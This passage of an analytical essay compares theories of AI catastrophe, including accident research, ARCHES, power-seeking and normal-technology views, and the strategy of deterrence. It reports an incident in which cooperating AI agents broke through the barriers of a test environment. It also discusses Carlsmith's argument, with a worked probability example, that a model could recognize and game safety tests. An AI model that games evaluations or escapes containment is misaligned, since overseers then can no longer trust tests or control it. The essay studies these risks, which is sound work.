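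Kasirzadeh names the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika among works that do not necessarily take the decisive view, though she also cites it as an example of separating existential risks from ordinary ones. The Overview has its own accumulative story, "Autonomous Economy", in which no single accident starts the trouble. People first let AI systems draft their emails, then run departments, and then make decisions too quickly for anyone to follow. They lose the skills to manage without the systems, and selection among the systems favours selfish ones. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, the story ends with AI systems pursuing their own goals, so its last step relies on rogue AI.

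| Account | What starts the harm | Why people do not stop it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational accidents | Faults, weak defences and poor decisions | They misread the system or react too late | Why the harm would reach everyone |
| Power-seeking | A capable system with the wrong goal | The system resists them | Why careful people would release it |
| Structural risk | A technology that changes people's incentives | Each party acts reasonably in its own position | Which changes are dangerous enough to matter |
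| Accumulation | Many smaller disruptions | Society has lost its ability to recover | Where the point of no return lies |

### What earlier work had already combined

Others applied these ideas to AI before CAIS did. In 2018, five years before the Overview, Maas applied Perrow's theory and Dietterich applied research on high-reliability organizations. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also covered much of the same material on human extinction.

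Critch and Krueger built their scheme around "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed. They described five ways a misaligned system of this kind might come into use. Developers might fail to coordinate with one another, fail to recognize how powerful the system was, or fail to recognize that it was misaligned. The system might also be deployed against their will, or somebody might deploy it on purpose. Critch and Krueger also listed four hazardous social conditions that could contribute to these events: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of people, human enfeeblement, and obstacles to open discussion of the danger.

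Most of the Overview's four sources have a rough counterpart in the older scheme. The older scheme is also closer to a theory in one respect, because it separates the event that would do the damage from the conditions that make the event more likely. The Overview lists races, accidents, misuse and rogue AI side by side and then has to explain how they lead to one another.

Critch and Krueger get this clarity by building the scale into a definition. An accident with a system that is unstoppable and can transform the planet could obviously be catastrophic, but somebody still has to show that such systems are possible. Critch and Krueger wanted to give researchers a way to think about a catastrophe, not to prove that one was likely, and they went through 29 technical research directions and the possible harms of each.

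CAIS widened the range of disasters to include some that need no prepotent AI, such as a terrorist attack using a leaked model. It also addressed a different audience. ARCHES gives researchers a list of technical problems, while the Overview gives executives advice on auditors, risk officers and release procedures. The shift in audience is a real contribution, but it concerns who should act more than how a catastrophe would happen.

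In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger also warn that a safety technique may work on present systems but fail on stronger ones, and meanwhile give people a false sense of security. This warning applies to much of the safety-engineering account. The main lesson of accident research is that organizations should learn from small failures. Relying on that lesson is safe only if the next system will fail in similar ways, and a good record with weaker models could lead a company to trust its methods for too long.

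### The same engineering, other conclusions

Some people who draw on the same sources as CAIS do not share its concern with existential risk. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe use real incidents to criticize the 2016 idea of an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. They argue that researchers need to study the people and institutions around an AI system to understand how it failed. In his later chapter, Dobbe repeats their finding that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents, and complains that recent work on AI safety has concentrated on the mathematics of objectives, data and models.

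This criticism fits the 2016 paper better than it fits CAIS, which also treats safety as a property of people and technology together. Dobbe disagrees with CAIS about whose safety comes first. He wants hazard analysis to do justice to "those bearing the brunt of AI systems" and to strengthen the rule of law. His cases are families wrongly accused of fraud and neighbourhoods with too many police. Leveson's method starts from whatever losses the analysts choose, so an engineer could apply it faithfully to problems like these without ever considering extinction.

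Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They argue that people can keep control by familiar means, including fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and permissions that give a program only the access it needs. They want governments to build resilience, so that society can absorb harm from any source. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

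All of these remedies would fit in the Textbook. The two positions differ over how capable AI will become and how quickly people will hand power to it, which accident research cannot settle. Safety engineering supports patience and ordinary regulation if AI stays within limits that operators can enforce, but delay and strict controls if AI may exceed them. The catastrophic conclusion therefore comes from these assumptions about AI rather than from safety engineering.

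The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports both sides. Independent barriers between the test and the internet would probably have prevented it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the barriers, unlike a circuit breaker for a power line, had to withstand hundreds of agents looking for a way through, and the company's staff did not know that the agents were cooperating.

### When the system works against its operators

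Alignment researchers object that accident theory assumes a machine, such as a plane or reactor, that may fail but does not oppose the people who run it. Carlsmith points out that an AI with a problematic goal might try to look safer than it is if it understood that passing a test would give it more freedom later, and the test would then measure how well the AI recognizes tests.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the company's test, and a dangerous one that makes no effort to hide passes 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

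(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 1.1 percent.

If a dangerous model can recognize the test and pass it 95 percent of the time, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5 percent.

The company ran the same test and got the same result in both cases, but in the second it learned almost nothing. Repeating the test would not help much, because the model would recognize it again.

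A system can defeat a test without planning to. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studied simulated organisms that copied themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from multiplying faster over time, so he paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognize, they evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time, so some still passed the test.

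Nothing in that simulation planned or understood what it was doing. The behaviour arose through selection, because only the organisms that passed the test survived to multiply. Passive and adversarial technology are therefore less distinct than the objection suggests. A company that keeps retraining a model until it passes its tests may select for the same kind of behaviour, even if no AI is scheming.

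The best reply to the objection comes from security engineering, which has always dealt with opponents. Carlsmith himself names computer security as perhaps the closest comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a security mindset and warn that seemingly harmless errors can lead to disaster through clever adversaries or correlated failures. Systemic models can also accommodate adversaries, as Mylius's analysis of a possibly scheming agent showed, so accident theory in this broader sense applies even to an uncooperative machine.

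Security engineering also has limits. Security engineers learn a great deal from break-ins, and they usually face opponents of roughly human ability. An AI that understood computers better than its overseers might find weaknesses they had never considered, and its first successful break-in might be catastrophic. Carlsmith compares the problem to storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. He thinks the building that held such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, which bridges are not required to do. He also finds the safety record of high-security biological laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting.

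This comparison also shows that the accident account can identify weak points in the building and in the organization that runs it, but not how strong the walls must be, because that depends on what is inside. Perrow came closest to addressing this when he advised abandoning some technologies. CAIS left out that advice, although it is the part of his book most suited to a theory of catastrophe.

### CAIS's later strategy

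Hendrycks's more recent work relies much less on accident research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, takes its main ideas from nuclear strategy. It recommends deterrence, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Under the form of deterrence it describes, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that made a reckless bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres.

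Loss of control is still one of the dangers this strategy addresses, so Hendrycks has not abandoned his earlier concerns. But the main problem is now how states can restrain one another, and a better safety culture inside a company would not solve it. The change suggests that he does not regard the combined ideas of Perrow, Reason and Leveson as a complete theory of AI catastrophe.

Some of the older ideas could apply to the newer strategy. A government would have to judge whether a rival's project was dangerous using partial and possibly misleading intelligence, and it might have little time. Each side would watch the other for signs of an attack and might mistake an ordinary data-centre failure for sabotage. These are complex interactions in a tightly coupled system, and an accident could start the war that the threats were supposed to prevent.
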